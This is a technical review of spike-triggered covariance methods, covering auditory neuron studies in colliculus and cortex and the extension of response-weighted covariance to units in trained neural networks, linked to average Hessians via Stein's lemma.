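They called a neuron's second-order structure significant if at least one singular value in at least one channel exceeded the estimated noise. (For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.) With a threshold of 1.6 standard deviations above the noise, 132 of the 178 neurons qualified, and with a threshold of 3, 102 did. The number in the abstract is 120, which matches neither count.

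The structure was concentrated around each neuron's best frequency, where its linear response is strongest. The largest singular value came from the best-frequency channel in 92 of the 132 neurons, and from within half an octave of it in 97%. For 84% of neurons, the unbroken range of significant channels around the best frequency was no wider than two thirds of an octave. Lyzwa and colleagues contrast this with the visual cortex, where some nonlinear influences come from outside the region that drives a neuron directly.

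They also compared the timing of the leading singular vector with that of the STA at the best frequency. In 47% of neurons the delays agreed to within 1.1 milliseconds, and the vector had either the same sign as the STA or the opposite sign. In most of the others the vector's delay was longer, usually by 5 to 30 milliseconds, and in about 10% it was shorter.

### Testing the colliculus result

Each neuron had 220 chances to qualify, and Lyzwa and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. Neighbouring channels overlap, so the tests are not independent. A typical receptive field in the colliculus is about a third of an octave wide, which suggests about 17 independent tests across the 5.8 octaves. The table gives the chance that a neuron with no second-order structure would qualify, if each channel counts as one test at the stated error rate.

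| Threshold | Neurons that qualified | Chance with 17 independent tests | Chance with 220 independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 standard deviations (p = 0.05) | 74% | 58% | over 99.99% |
| 3 standard deviations (p = 0.001) | 57% | 2% | 20% |

The count of 132 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the count of 102 is hard to explain by chance. The real error rates may differ from these. Lyzwa and colleagues estimated the noise from random one-minute pieces of the recording, each with about a tenth of the spikes. Chance fluctuations in such a piece should be about three times as large as in the whole recording, so the thresholds would be stricter than they look.

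The location of the effects is better evidence than their number. False positives would be spread over the whole frequency range, and fewer than one in five would fall within half an octave of the best frequency. The observed 97% rules out chance as the main explanation, but the effects could still be a side effect of the neuron's linear response, which is strongest at the same frequency.

Such a side effect is likely because the ripple's envelope is not Gaussian. The ripple hardly changes within 50 milliseconds, so the input in one channel is close to a sine wave of fixed amplitude. Sine waves with the same rate and amplitude, taken at all starting phases, form a circle in the space of inputs, so selecting inputs by their value along one direction also changes the variance along the perpendicular direction. Suppose the circle is scaled to have variance 1 in both directions, and a neuron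 fires whenever the projection on a single filter exceeds half its maximum. Among the inputs before spikes, the mean square rises to 1.41 along the filter and falls to 0.59 along the perpendicular direction, even though the perpendicular direction has no effect on this neuron. With Gaussian noise, the mean square along the perpendicular direction would have stayed at 1.

The change in the matrix is proportional to cos ω(τ₁ + τ₂), so it appears as stripes at right angles to the diagonal. Lyzwa and colleagues describe such stripes as typical of their neurons at the best frequency. A real quadratic preference could also produce them, so the stripes can't be used to distinguish the two causes.

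Some neurons fire almost only during ripples with a particular spacing and speed, so the inputs before their spikes share correlations that the average over the whole sound lacks. To remove these correlations, Lyzwa and colleagues moved each spike by a random amount of up to 12.5 milliseconds in either direction, recomputed the covariance matrix, and subtracted the result from the original, rather than subtracting the covariance of all inputs. This correction raises another problem, because what remained was more than ten times weaker than either matrix.

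Moving a spike by a few milliseconds changes the phase of the ripple but barely changes its rate. The subtraction therefore keeps structure that depends on phase, including the side effect of a single filter, and removes most of the rest. For example, a neuron that fires whenever the level fluctuates 100 times a second, at any phase, would give nearly the same matrix before and after the shift, so its preference would almost vanish from the difference. The STA misses this kind of preference, and the covariance is most useful for finding it. For slow fluctuations, the shift covers only part of a cycle, so the subtraction also removes some of the phase-dependent structure (about 64% of it at 10 Hz).

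The comparison with the STA has problems too. Lyzwa and colleagues left the STA in when they computed their matrices. In the exact cases for Gaussian inputs, a neuron with one filter and an accelerating response then has a raised mean square along that filter. A leading singular vector with the same delay as the STA may therefore be the STA again. The finding of "same" and "opposite" patterns is also doubtful, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary (v and −v give the same matrix vvᵀ). Lyzwa and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sign, and they report that about half the neurons had each pattern, which is what arbitrary signs would produce.

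Treating the channels separately can also miss features that combine frequencies. If cell B combined two frequencies instead of two time bins, the 220 separate matrices would show nothing, because the entries that could show the combination are in the more than 99% of the joint matrix that this analysis leaves out. Lyzwa and colleagues propose extending the analysis to pairs of frequencies.

Lyzwa and colleagues argue that much of the nonlinearity arises within the colliculus. They found it at the same frequencies as the neuron's linear response, and they reason that a nonlinearity inherited from earlier stations would have no particular relation to that response. But inputs to the colliculus are themselves arranged by frequency, so an inherited nonlinearity would also tend to appear near the neuron's best frequency. They mention this possibility at the end of their discussion.

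### One filter or two?

An experiment with the same kind of sound gave a different result in the colliculus. Atencio, Sharpee and Schreiner (2012), in *Receptive field dimensionality increases from the auditory midbrain to cortex*, searched for maximally informative dimensions, the directions whose projections carry the most information about when spikes occur. This search does not require Gaussian inputs. For each neuron, they found a first filter and then the second filter that added the most information.

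In the colliculus, the first filter alone carried a median of 92% of the information that the two filters carried together, and less than 75% in only one neuron. The second filter seldom had a recognisable shape. The first filter was nearly the same as the STA, with a median correlation of 0.95. Atencio and colleagues conclude that one filter, followed by a suitable nonlinear function, is enough to describe these neurons.

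The two results may be compatible. A neuron with one filter and a sharp threshold would have significant second-order structure in the analysis by Lyzwa and colleagues, but a second filter would add almost nothing. A weak second preference could also be statistically significant and still carry little information. Atencio and colleagues worked with neurons that had a clear STA, so their result is weak evidence about neurons that ignore the phase of the envelope. Lyzwa and colleagues cite work by Andoni and Pollak on bats as support for several features in the colliculus. In that work, about half the neurons seemed to add the squares of two filter outputs, and the other half seemed to subtract one square from the other.

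In the cortex, a second filter matters much more. Atencio, Sharpee and Schreiner (2008), in *Cooperative Nonlinearities in Auditory Cortical Neurons*, had already run the same search on 247 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetised cats. The first filter carried only 62% of the information the two filters carried together. Firing usually rose as the sound became more like this first filter, which resembled the STA. Firing also rose when the sound resembled either the second filter or its negative, so the second filter is a quadratic feature that the STA cannot detect.

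The symmetry index is the difference between the total firing rates for positive and negative projections, divided by their sum. An index of 1 means the neuron fires only for positive projections, and 0 means the sign makes no difference. The average index was 0.57 for the first filter and 0.01 for the second.

Together, the two filters typically carried 28% more information than the sum of what each carried separately, and for 37% of the neurons they carried over 50% more. All these figures come from stretches of sound that were not used to find the filters, so they are not a product of overfitting.

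The 2008 experiment did not use the covariance. Atencio and colleagues describe the ripple's amplitude distribution as Gaussian, which is plausible for the sound wave, since it adds up hundreds of tones with random phases. But their inputs were envelopes, and the envelope in one channel is still a sine wave. As a check, they also played some of the neurons a noisier sound, the sum of 16 independent ripples, which is much closer to Gaussian. The STAs from the two sounds had a mean correlation of 0.73, so at least the first-order results do not depend heavily on the ripple.

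In *Distinct Manifestations of Cooperative, Multidimensional Stimulus Representations in Different Auditory Forebrain Stations*, Shih, Yuan and colleagues (2020) asked where along the pathway the second filter becomes important. They compared the thalamus with two areas of cat cortex, the anterior auditory field and the primary auditory cortex. They also repeated a short ripple 50 times to estimate the total information in a neuron's spikes without assuming any filters. The table gives the median share of that total.

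| Station | Neurons | STA | First filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 61 | 31% | 37% | 40% |
| Anterior auditory field | 116 | 23% | 31% | 39% |
| Primary auditory cortex | 312 | 25% | 33% | 39% |

Adding a second filter raised the information by 8% in the thalamus, 26% in the anterior field and 18% in the primary cortex. In both cortical areas, compared with the first filter, the second was most sensitive to sound that arrived typically 24 to 30 milliseconds earlier, and its best frequency was often more than half an octave away. Shih and colleagues suggest that it captures the context in which the main feature occurs. In rats, *Plasticity of Multidimensional Receptive Fields in Core Rat Auditory Cortex* also reports two filters per neuron, with the first dominant.

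Two filters describe these cells clearly better than one, but they leave about 60% of the information in the spikes unexplained. Predictions for a new ripple were even worse. In the primary cortex, the STA captured on average 8% of the predictable variance, the first filter 12%, and the pair 13%.

### More than two filters

These experiments stopped at two informative directions because searching for more takes too much data, so they can't show whether a neuron has more than two. Maximum noise entropy, a method that fits a quadratic model to the responses, allows any number. *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex* (Lu, Ang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Atencio and Sharpee applied this method to cat cortex with the ripple and the noisier sound, and again found several features per neuron. Kozlov and Gentner had earlier found the same in the auditory forebrain of starlings.

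Lu and colleagues used natural sounds. They recorded from 74 neurons in 25 anaesthetised mice while playing the ultrasonic calls of other mice, and they played starling song, raised in pitch, to 54 of the neurons. Each input s had 384 entries, for 32 frequency bands at 12 moments. The model is

P(spike | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(a + h·s + sᵀJs))

where the number a sets the overall firing rate, h is a linear filter and J is a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of J are the quadratic features. In this form a negative eigenvalue means that the feature excites the neuron and a positive one that it inhibits it.

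On average a neuron had 6.85 significant excitatory features and 8.17 inhibitory ones. These numbers changed with the sound, however, even in the same neurons:

| Sound | Neurons | Excitatory features | Inhibitory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse calls | 54 | 5.86 | 7.70 |
| Starling song | the same 54 | 8.20 | 8.81 |
| Mouse calls | 34 others | 6.44 | 7.29 |
| Pure tones | the same 34 | 1.38 | 6.18 |

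Lu and colleagues suggest that starling song may cover more of the space of possible sounds in the same amount of time. If so, the feature counts depend on how much of a neuron's behaviour a given sound can bring out, as well as on how many features the neuron has.

Models fitted to one sound also predicted responses to the other poorly. On held-out responses to the sound used for fitting, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with the recordings, after an adjustment for the neurons' variability. The correlation was 0.05 when models fitted to mouse calls were tested on starling song, and 0.01 in the other direction. Overfitting may be one reason, since the model has more than 74,000 parameters and each recording provided at most 14,000 time steps of distinct sound. The neurons may also have adapted differently to the two sounds.

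This is also one of the few experiments to test the covariance directly on natural sounds. Across both kinds of vocalisation, the covariance method's predictions reached a correlation of 0.077, against 0.34 for maximum noise entropy. The comparison put the covariance method at an unnecessary disadvantage. Lu and colleagues took the eigenvectors of the covariance of the inputs before spikes, and they don't mention subtracting the covariance of all inputs or whitening. Animal calls have strong correlations across time and frequency, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would partly describe the calls. The result still shows how badly the simplest version of the method performs when the inputs are far from Gaussian.

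Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016), in *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, instead fitted a small artificial network to each neuron. They recorded from 76 neurons in ferret auditory cortex during 20 five-second clips of speech, ferret calls and environmental sounds. Each network had 20 hidden units, each with its own filter over the previous 100 milliseconds of sound, followed by an S-shaped function. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed the weights of unnecessary units towards zero.

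Between one and seven hidden units per neuron remained effective, meaning that each contributed at least 5% of the summed variance of the hidden units' weighted outputs. Four neurons had one effective unit, 32 had two (always one excitatory and one inhibitory), and the rest had three or more. The networks predicted responses to new sounds with an average correlation of 0.73, again adjusted for variability, compared with 0.67 for a single filter with a nonlinear output and 0.60 for a filter alone. They did better than the single filter with a nonlinear output for 70 of the 76 neurons. They also picked up influences from a wider average range of frequencies (0.83 octaves, up from 0.54) and times (28 milliseconds, up from 14).

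The upper limit of seven is compatible with the roughly 15 features in mice because the methods counted differently. Lu and colleagues included every direction that passed a significance test, while Harper and colleagues used a penalty that favours few units and then ignored those with small effects. The species and the sounds also differed. Recent work has extended to areas beyond the primary cortex. *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* analysed responses to speech and to combinations of ripples in one such area in three ferrets.

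The fitted networks also suggest how the features combine. In 31 of the 32 neurons with two effective units, stronger inhibition made the output less sensitive to excitation, much like the gain control that Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli studied in the retina. For the 36 neurons with more than one excitatory unit, Harper and colleagues left on only one excitatory unit at a time and added up the responses. In 24 of these neurons, the sum reached the level of a strong response less than half as often as the full network did. These neurons respond strongly only when several features occur together, which their filters would not reveal without measuring how they interact.

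## Units that give continuous values instead of spikes

The hidden units in the networks that Harper and colleagues fitted to ferret neurons return a number for every input, as does any unit in a trained network. Without spikes, there is no predefined set of inputs to select. The covariance method needs only a small change to handle continuous values, but conventions that do little harm with spikes can then give misleading results.

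### Weighting inputs by the response

The spike-triggered formulas already weight each input by its number of spikes, and nothing in the algebra requires whole numbers. If yₙ is the response to the n-th input, the response-weighted mean and covariance are

a = Σ yₙxₙ / Σ yₙ

C_y = Σ yₙ (xₙ − a)(xₙ − a)ᵀ / Σ yₙ

where the sums now run over all inputs. As before, the last step is to subtract C_all and find the eigenvectors. *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) describes the spike-triggered statistics in the same terms, as response-weighted averages of the input entries and of their products.

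The proof for Gaussian inputs still holds because the weights, like spike probability, depend only on the part of the input inside the relevant subspace.

In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) applied this version to the excitatory current entering 13 ganglion cells in mouse retina, measured while a spot of light flickered with Gaussian noise. The current-weighted covariance had two significant eigenvectors. In all 13 cells, the current-weighted means at high and low contrast lay almost entirely in the plane of these eigenvectors.

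Cui and colleagues also fitted a model based on the retina's circuitry, which multiplies the output of an excitatory filter by a suppressive factor between 0 and 1. The model's two filters lay in the plane spanned by the covariance eigenvectors but did not match the eigenvectors themselves, which have to be perpendicular. Predictions from that plane were nearly as accurate as the model's. But the response was not a product of two simple functions when expressed in terms of the eigenvectors, so the covariance analysis did not reveal that suppression scales the excitation.

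The currents, unlike the spikes, were also sufficient to measure how the response depended on both projections together. The published formula averages over time without dividing by the total current, so the irrelevant directions cancel only if the current has a mean of 1.

### Negative responses

A network's outputs can be negative, and dividing by Σ yₙ can then give a negative "variance". Suppose a unit returns z + 0.1, where z = w·x, w has length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian white noise of variance 1. The outputs, used as weights, average 0.1, so the weighted mean along w is 1/0.1 = 10 and the weighted "variance" is 1 − 10² = −99. If the constant were 10 instead of 0.1, the mean would be 0.1 and the variance 0.99, even though the constant doesn't affect which inputs produce the largest outputs and the next layer could easily cancel it.

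It is safer to subtract the mean response ȳ and leave out the division:

b = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ) xₙ

M = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ) xₙxₙᵀ

Adding a constant to the output no longer changes b or M, and multiplying the output by a positive constant only rescales them. The unit above gives b = w and M = 0 for any constant, which correctly describes a linear preference. With Gaussian white noise, M equals both the second Wiener kernel K₂ and the average of the unit's Hessian. Mano and Clark (2017), in *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels…*, allow continuous and negative responses for the same reason, and point out that the response-weighted covariance is proportional to the kernel only when the mean response is zero.

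If the mean response ȳ is positive, M/ȳ is the change in the weighted mean square, without subtracting the weighted mean a. Subtracting that mean gives M/ȳ − aaᵀ.

### The centring problem for rectified units

The choice between these two forms matters most for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a unit that returns y = max(0, z), the averages over the bell curve are 0.40 for y, 0.50 for yz and 0.80 for yz². The weighted mean along w is therefore 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, and the weighted mean square is 0.80/0.40 = 2. Subtracting the square of the weighted mean, 1.57, gives a weighted variance of 0.43.

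All inputs together have variance 1. With the mean left in, w has an eigenvalue of +1 and looks excitatory. With the mean subtracted, its eigenvalue is −0.57 and it looks suppressive. Adding a constant inside the rectifier, as most networks do, changes the sizes but not the disagreement:

| Unit | Share of inputs that activate it | Weighted mean | Mean square (mean left in) | Variance (mean subtracted) |
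|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z + 2) | 97.7% | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| max(0, z) | 50% | 1.25 | 2 | 0.43 |
| max(0, z − 2) | 2.3% | 2.68 | 7.36 | 0.18 |

Both results are correct. The inputs that activate the unit lie far from the overall average but close to one another. The labels fail for the same reason as with the earlier cell that squared only positive projections: positive and negative projections have different effects.

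Splitting the response into two parts makes this clearer:

max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|

The first part is odd, so it changes sign with z, and the second is even, so it doesn't. When the inputs are symmetric about zero, b depends only on the odd part of a response and M only on the even part. The even part here grows as z moves away from zero in either direction, so M has a positive eigenvalue. Subtracting the mean makes the eigenvalue depend on the odd part as well, which turns it negative.

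When a cell has more than one filter, subtracting the mean can suggest the wrong kind of interaction between them. Mano and Clark simulated a cell that rectifies the outputs of two filters and adds them, like a network with two hidden ReLUs. The STA was a mixture of the two filters. The recovered directions spanned the right plane however they handled the STA.

The signs of the eigenvalues depend on whether the mean is subtracted. Suppose the two filters are perpendicular and the unit returns the sum of their rectified outputs. If the mean is not subtracted, both eigenvalues are +0.5, as expected for two equivalent excitatory filters. Subtracting the mean changes the eigenvalue along the sum of the filters to −0.29 and leaves the one along their difference at +0.5. The unit then appears to have one excitatory and one suppressive direction, although neither filter lowers its output.

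*Stimulus-dependent correlations in threshold-crossing spiking neurons* (2009) describes an extreme biological example. The model neuron fires when its filtered input reaches a threshold, so the projection is the same at every spike and its variance is zero. If the mean is not subtracted, the mean square of the projection is the threshold squared. The direction then looks excitatory if the threshold is more than one standard deviation from the mean, and cannot be detected if it is exactly one standard deviation away.

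For trained networks, it is better to report b and M separately, without subtracting the mean. Like the STA, b belongs in the subspace regardless of M.

### Products of two inputs

A unit that returns x₁x₂ has a mean response of zero, so the version with division is undefined. It also has b = 0, because reversing the signs of both entries leaves the product unchanged. The second-order matrix is

M = [0, 1; 1, 0]

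which is the same as ΔC for cell B in the four-point example, with eigenvalue +1 along the sum of the two entries and −1 along their difference. For this unit, M describes the whole response, because putting it into the second-order Wiener expansion gives back x₁x₂ exactly.

The same holds for a product of any two projections, (u·x)(v·x), where u and v have length 1. The eigenvalues are c + 1 along u + v and c − 1 along u − v, where c = u·v is the overlap between u and v. They are +1 and −1 when u and v are perpendicular, and +2 and 0 when u and v are identical, which is the earlier result for a squared projection. A multiplicative interaction would therefore give M one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but finding such a pair doesn't prove that the interaction is multiplicative, because the same function can be written as a difference of two squares.

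The eigenvectors don't separate the factors of a product. In *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025) tested a product of two projections on inputs with 1,500 entries. A single eigenvalue stood out above the rest, and its eigenvector overlapped equally with both factors.

### Transforming the output

The experimenter can weight each input by any function T(y) of the output instead of the raw output y. T(y) also depends only on the relevant subspace, so the Gaussian proof still applies. The simplest alternative is a threshold, which gives weight 1 to inputs whose output exceeds some value and 0 to the rest. Another is to analyse the positive part, max(0, y), and the negative part, max(0, −y), separately.

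The result for the product x₁x₂ is easier to read when the positive and negative parts of the output are separated. The inputs have a mean square of 3.57 along the sum and 0.43 along the difference when they are weighted by the positive part. Weighting by the negative part swaps the two values. Inputs that raise the output vary mostly along the sum, and those that lower it vary mostly along the difference.

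Some units are invisible until the experimenter transforms the output. Consider

y = z³ − 3z

With Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so b is zero. M is also zero because the response is an odd function of z. We therefore can't recover w from b or M, even though the output varies widely with z.

Thresholding the output at zero reveals the direction w. The output is positive when z is between −1.73 and 0, or above 1.73. These ranges contain 45.8% and 4.2% of all inputs, so about eleven in twelve of the inputs that pass the threshold have a negative z. When inputs are weighted by the raw output, the few above 1.73 have outputs large enough to balance the many with negative z. The threshold gives all the inputs that pass it the same weight, so the two groups no longer balance and their mean along w is −0.44.

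The sign of this mean is easy to misread. It points towards negative z, although the largest outputs come from large positive z. Other transformations expose the same direction through the covariance instead:

| Weight for y = z³ − 3z | Weighted mean along w | Weighted mean square along w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if y is positive, otherwise 0 | −0.44 | 1 |
| positive part of y | 0 | 2.24 |
| y² | 0 | 7 |

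The negative part also gives a mean square of 2.24. The raw output is the positive part minus the negative part, so the effect disappears from M.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, work out when a suitable transformation exists. For a response that depends on one projection z, they find the lowest degree of polynomial in z that correlates with some function of the output. If this degree is 1, a transformation can expose the direction through the mean, but if it is 2, the covariance is needed. This lowest degree is 2 for even polynomial responses and 1 for all other polynomial responses. It also governs how many inputs an efficient method needs. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extend the theory to several directions, including those of ReLU networks with constants inside the rectifiers.

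Powers of the output are often enough to change the covariance. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) found in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that either the output or its square does so for every polynomial of degree below 20.

For a few response functions, no transformation of the output reveals the feature through the mean or variance. Damian and colleagues give the example y = z²exp(−z²), a smooth function with one hump on each side of zero. An output of 0.2 comes from inputs with z² = 0.26 about 68% of the time and from inputs with z² = 2.54 about 32% of the time. The average of z² for that output is therefore 1, the same as for all inputs. This holds at every output level, and the mean of z is always zero by symmetry, so reweighting the levels can't change either the mean or the variance.

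The experimenter can break such a coincidence by changing the variance of the noise. If the inputs have variance 2, weighting by the raw output gives a mean square of 1.2 along w, well below 2. The cubic unit also becomes detectable at variance 2, because b is then 6w. Defilippis and colleagues describe most responses of this kind as fine-tuned and unstable, with the notable exception of parity, where a unit returns only the sign of a product of several projections.

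### When thresholding helps and when it discards information

Thresholding a unit's output can destroy information about the directions it responds to. A unit that returns x₁x₂x₃ has b = 0 and M = 0, but weighting the inputs by the square of the output gives a mean square of 3 along each of the three directions. Thresholding the output at zero turns this unit into a parity unit. Any two of the three entries are then independent of the output, so the selected inputs have the same mean and covariance as all inputs, and no later transformation of the output can change this.

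Thresholds are most useful when a few very large outputs dominate the averages. For a linear unit, it takes about 57% more inputs to estimate b to the same accuracy from the output's sign than from its raw value. For a unit that returns z⁵, it takes only about 37% as many inputs with the sign as with the raw value, because the raw average depends heavily on rare extreme inputs.

Selecting only strong responses also discards the information in weak ones. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, studied how to recover a direction w from squared projections. With the outputs scaled to average 1, their best weight for an input with output y approaches 1 − 1/y, which is strongly negative when y is small. An input with a tiny output must be nearly perpendicular to w, so giving it a negative weight lowers the weighted variance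 along directions perpendicular to w. They prove that nonnegative weights cannot do as well.

Mondelli and Montanari also tried to recover a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* from simulated optical measurements. Their weighting gave a good estimate with 4 measurements per unknown. An older method, which discards the largest measurements and keeps the rest unchanged, needed 12 for a similar result.

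But the best weighting depends on the response function, which is usually unknown for a trained network. Kovačević and colleagues simulated an output that was the absolute value of one of two projections, chosen at random for each input. The best weighting for a single projection did poorly, and the second eigenvector picked up the relevant subspace only with more than 19 inputs per dimension. A weighting designed for the mixture needed fewer than 7. When the response function is unknown, it is reasonable to store the raw outputs and compare several transformations, allowing for the increased chance of a false positive.

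### Silent units, saturation and class scores

A rectified unit may return zero for every random input. If a unit returns max(0, z − 5), only about one input in 3.5 million activates it, so a run of a million inputs will probably never activate it. All the statistics are then zero, or undefined if they involve division. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises the share of inputs that activate the unit to 0.6%. Someone with access to the network's internals can instead record the weighted sum before the rectifier, which varies even when the output does not.

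Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, found dead filters when they fed a million random patterns to a small image classifier. Replacing its rectifiers with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, solved the problem, but the resulting averages describe an altered network.

Saturating functions such as tanh cause milder difficulties. When the incoming signal is strong, most outputs lie near −1 or 1, so the raw value already behaves like a thresholded one. Because tanh is one-to-one, its inverse recovers the incoming signal. This fails once the output is rounded to exactly 1, which happens at an input of about 9 in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

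Class scores raise the question of which output to study. Most classifiers convert their raw scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Each probability depends on all the scores. Suppose the score for "dog" is x₁ and the only other score, for "cat", is x₂². The probability of "dog" falls as x₂ moves away from zero in either direction, so x₂ appears as a suppressive direction even though the dog score doesn't depend on it. x₂ therefore belongs in an explanation of the classifier's choice but not in an explanation of the dog score. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, but no analysis of the probabilities alone can detect anything that raises all scores equally.

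Weighting inputs by probability can also put nearly all the weight on a few of them, which weighting by the raw score avoids. For a rare class, pₖ may be roughly proportional to exp(sₖ). If sₖ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a million weighted inputs are equivalent to only about 120 equally weighted ones.

Some black-box systems return only a label. Borji and Lin found that using only the labels from a handwritten-digit classifier made little difference to the average noise image for each digit. Weighting the images by the classifier's confidence, or keeping only those classified with high confidence, gave similar averages. They did not make the same comparison for the covariance.

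Labels are no use for studying classes that the noise never triggers. When Borji and Lin gave a million structured noise images to networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network never used 564 of the labels. Two others gave every image the same label. The noise images were much smaller than the photographs used in training, which may have made this worse. Each class's raw score would still have varied from image to image.

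For any one class, a label is also a two-valued output, and any transformation of a two-valued output just multiplies it by one constant and adds another. These transformations all give the same eigenvectors, so if a direction can't be detected from the labels, no choice of weights will reveal it.

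## Why the covariance measures a network's average curvature

For Gaussian white noise, the matrix M, the average of (y − ȳ)xxᵀ, equals the unit's average Hessian. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the unit's output with respect to its inputs. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each input, and its off-diagonal entries give the interactions, meaning the rate at which the effect of one input changes as another rises. The covariance method therefore measures the average curvature of a unit in a trained network, so its results can be compared with those of methods that compute derivatives directly.

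### Stein's lemma

The proof needs one property of the bell curve. In one dimension, the standard Gaussian density p(x) satisfies p′(x) = −x p(x), and differentiating again gives p″(x) = (x² − 1) p(x). If f is smooth and does not grow too fast, integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives from p to f:

E[f(x)(x² − 1)] = ∫ f(x) p″(x) dx = ∫ f″(x) p(x) dx = E[f″(x)]

The same steps work in any number of dimensions, where I is the identity matrix and ∇²f is the Hessian:

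E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)]

This is the second-order form of Stein's lemma. Its left side is M because xxᵀ averages to I over all inputs, so subtracting I from xxᵀ has the same effect as subtracting the mean response from f(x). Integrating by parts once gives the first-order form, E[f(x)x] = E[∇f(x)], where ∇f is the gradient, so b is the average gradient.

The Hessian of x₁x₂ is [0, 1; 1, 0] at every input, so M is the same matrix. By the lemma, b and M are both zero for the unit z³ − 3z, because its slope, 3z² − 3, and its curvature, 6z, both average to zero. The unit bends sharply, but its curvature is negative for negative z and positive for positive z, so the two sides cancel.

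Statisticians know this use of the lemma as principal Hessian directions, a method Li introduced in 1992. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) covers the case where the response is either 0 or 1. The average curvature is then the fraction of inputs with response 1 times the change in mean square among those inputs. When the responses are spikes, this is the spike-triggered covariance with the mean left in, so the two fields arrived at the same matrix. The survey also covers a unit that returns 1 inside a convex region symmetric about zero and 0 outside. Cutting off the tails of a bell curve always reduces its variance, so every relevant direction of such a unit has a negative eigenvalue.

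For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance C, Zhu (2021), in *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems*, gives the general form

E[f(x)(C⁻¹xxᵀC⁻¹ − C⁻¹)] = E[∇²f(x)]

The left side equals C⁻¹MC⁻¹, the expression that *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis* (2007) attributes to Li. The two inverses can matter a great deal. For example, if a unit returns x₁x₂ and its inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the eigenvalues of M are 3.24 along the sum and −0.04 along the difference, so the difference direction would be easy to lose in noise. Multiplying M by C⁻¹ on both sides changes them to +1 and −1, the function's actual curvatures in those directions. Inputs that are not Gaussian need a different weight, derived from their own density. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (2026) uses the first-order version of this weight to recover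 a network's filters.

### Curvature in a network made of linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Its Hessian is zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries, so second derivatives computed at a million random inputs would almost certainly all be zero. However, for the unit max(0, z), M is 0.40 along w.

The lemma fails here because its proof assumes that f has second derivatives. Its left side still has a meaning, however. Define the smoothed function as the average output when Gaussian noise of size σ surrounds a point x₀:

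f_σ(x₀) = E[f(x₀ + σu)]

where u is white noise of variance 1. Moving x₀ shifts the bell curve and leaves f alone, so the derivatives of f_σ fall on the density, which is smooth. This gives

∇²f_σ(x₀) = (1/σ²) E[f(x₀ + σu)(uuᵀ − I)]

for any f whose average exists. Zhu points out that f_σ has infinitely many derivatives even if f is not continuous. The response-weighted covariance therefore estimates the Hessian of the smoothed network. For a smooth network, this is also the average of the original Hessian, but for a ReLU network the two differ.

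A ReLU network curves only at the boundaries where its slope jumps. The slope of max(0, z − b) is 0 below b and 1 above it, so the slope of the smoothed unit is the share of the noise that lands above b. Shifting the noise slightly along w increases this share in proportion to the density at b, so the smoothed unit's curvature is p(b), the height of the bell curve at the threshold. At b = 0 this is 0.40, the value of M above.

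The units max(0, z + 2) and max(0, z − 2) both have an average curvature of 0.054, although most inputs activate the first and few activate the second. Their weighted mean squares differed widely only because each was divided by the unit's mean response. Without that division, M depends only on how much of the noise lands near the bend.

A network with one hidden layer adds up many such units. If it returns Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x − bⱼ), with every wⱼ of length 1, then

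M = Σ aⱼ p(bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

Someone who knows the weights can compute this sum without sampling. Bends in opposite directions can cancel. For example, max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) is flat until z = −1, rises until z = 1, and is then flat again. The upward bend at −1 and the downward bend at 1 are the same size, so M is zero and the direction appears only in b.

### Noise size as a choice of scale

If z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average curvature of max(0, z − b) is the density of z at b. This equals p(b/σ)/σ, where p is the standard normal density.

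| Noise size σ | Inputs that activate the unit with b = 3 | Curvature, b = 3 | Curvature, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.0044 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.081 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.038 | 0.040 |

At noise size σ = 1, the unit with b = 0 contributes 90 times as much curvature as the unit with b = 3. If both fed the same output, sampling error could easily hide the second unit's contribution. At σ = 3 the ratio is only 1.6. A unit with threshold b contributes the most curvature when σ equals b, so no single noise size is best for every unit, and very large noise reduces every unit's contribution.

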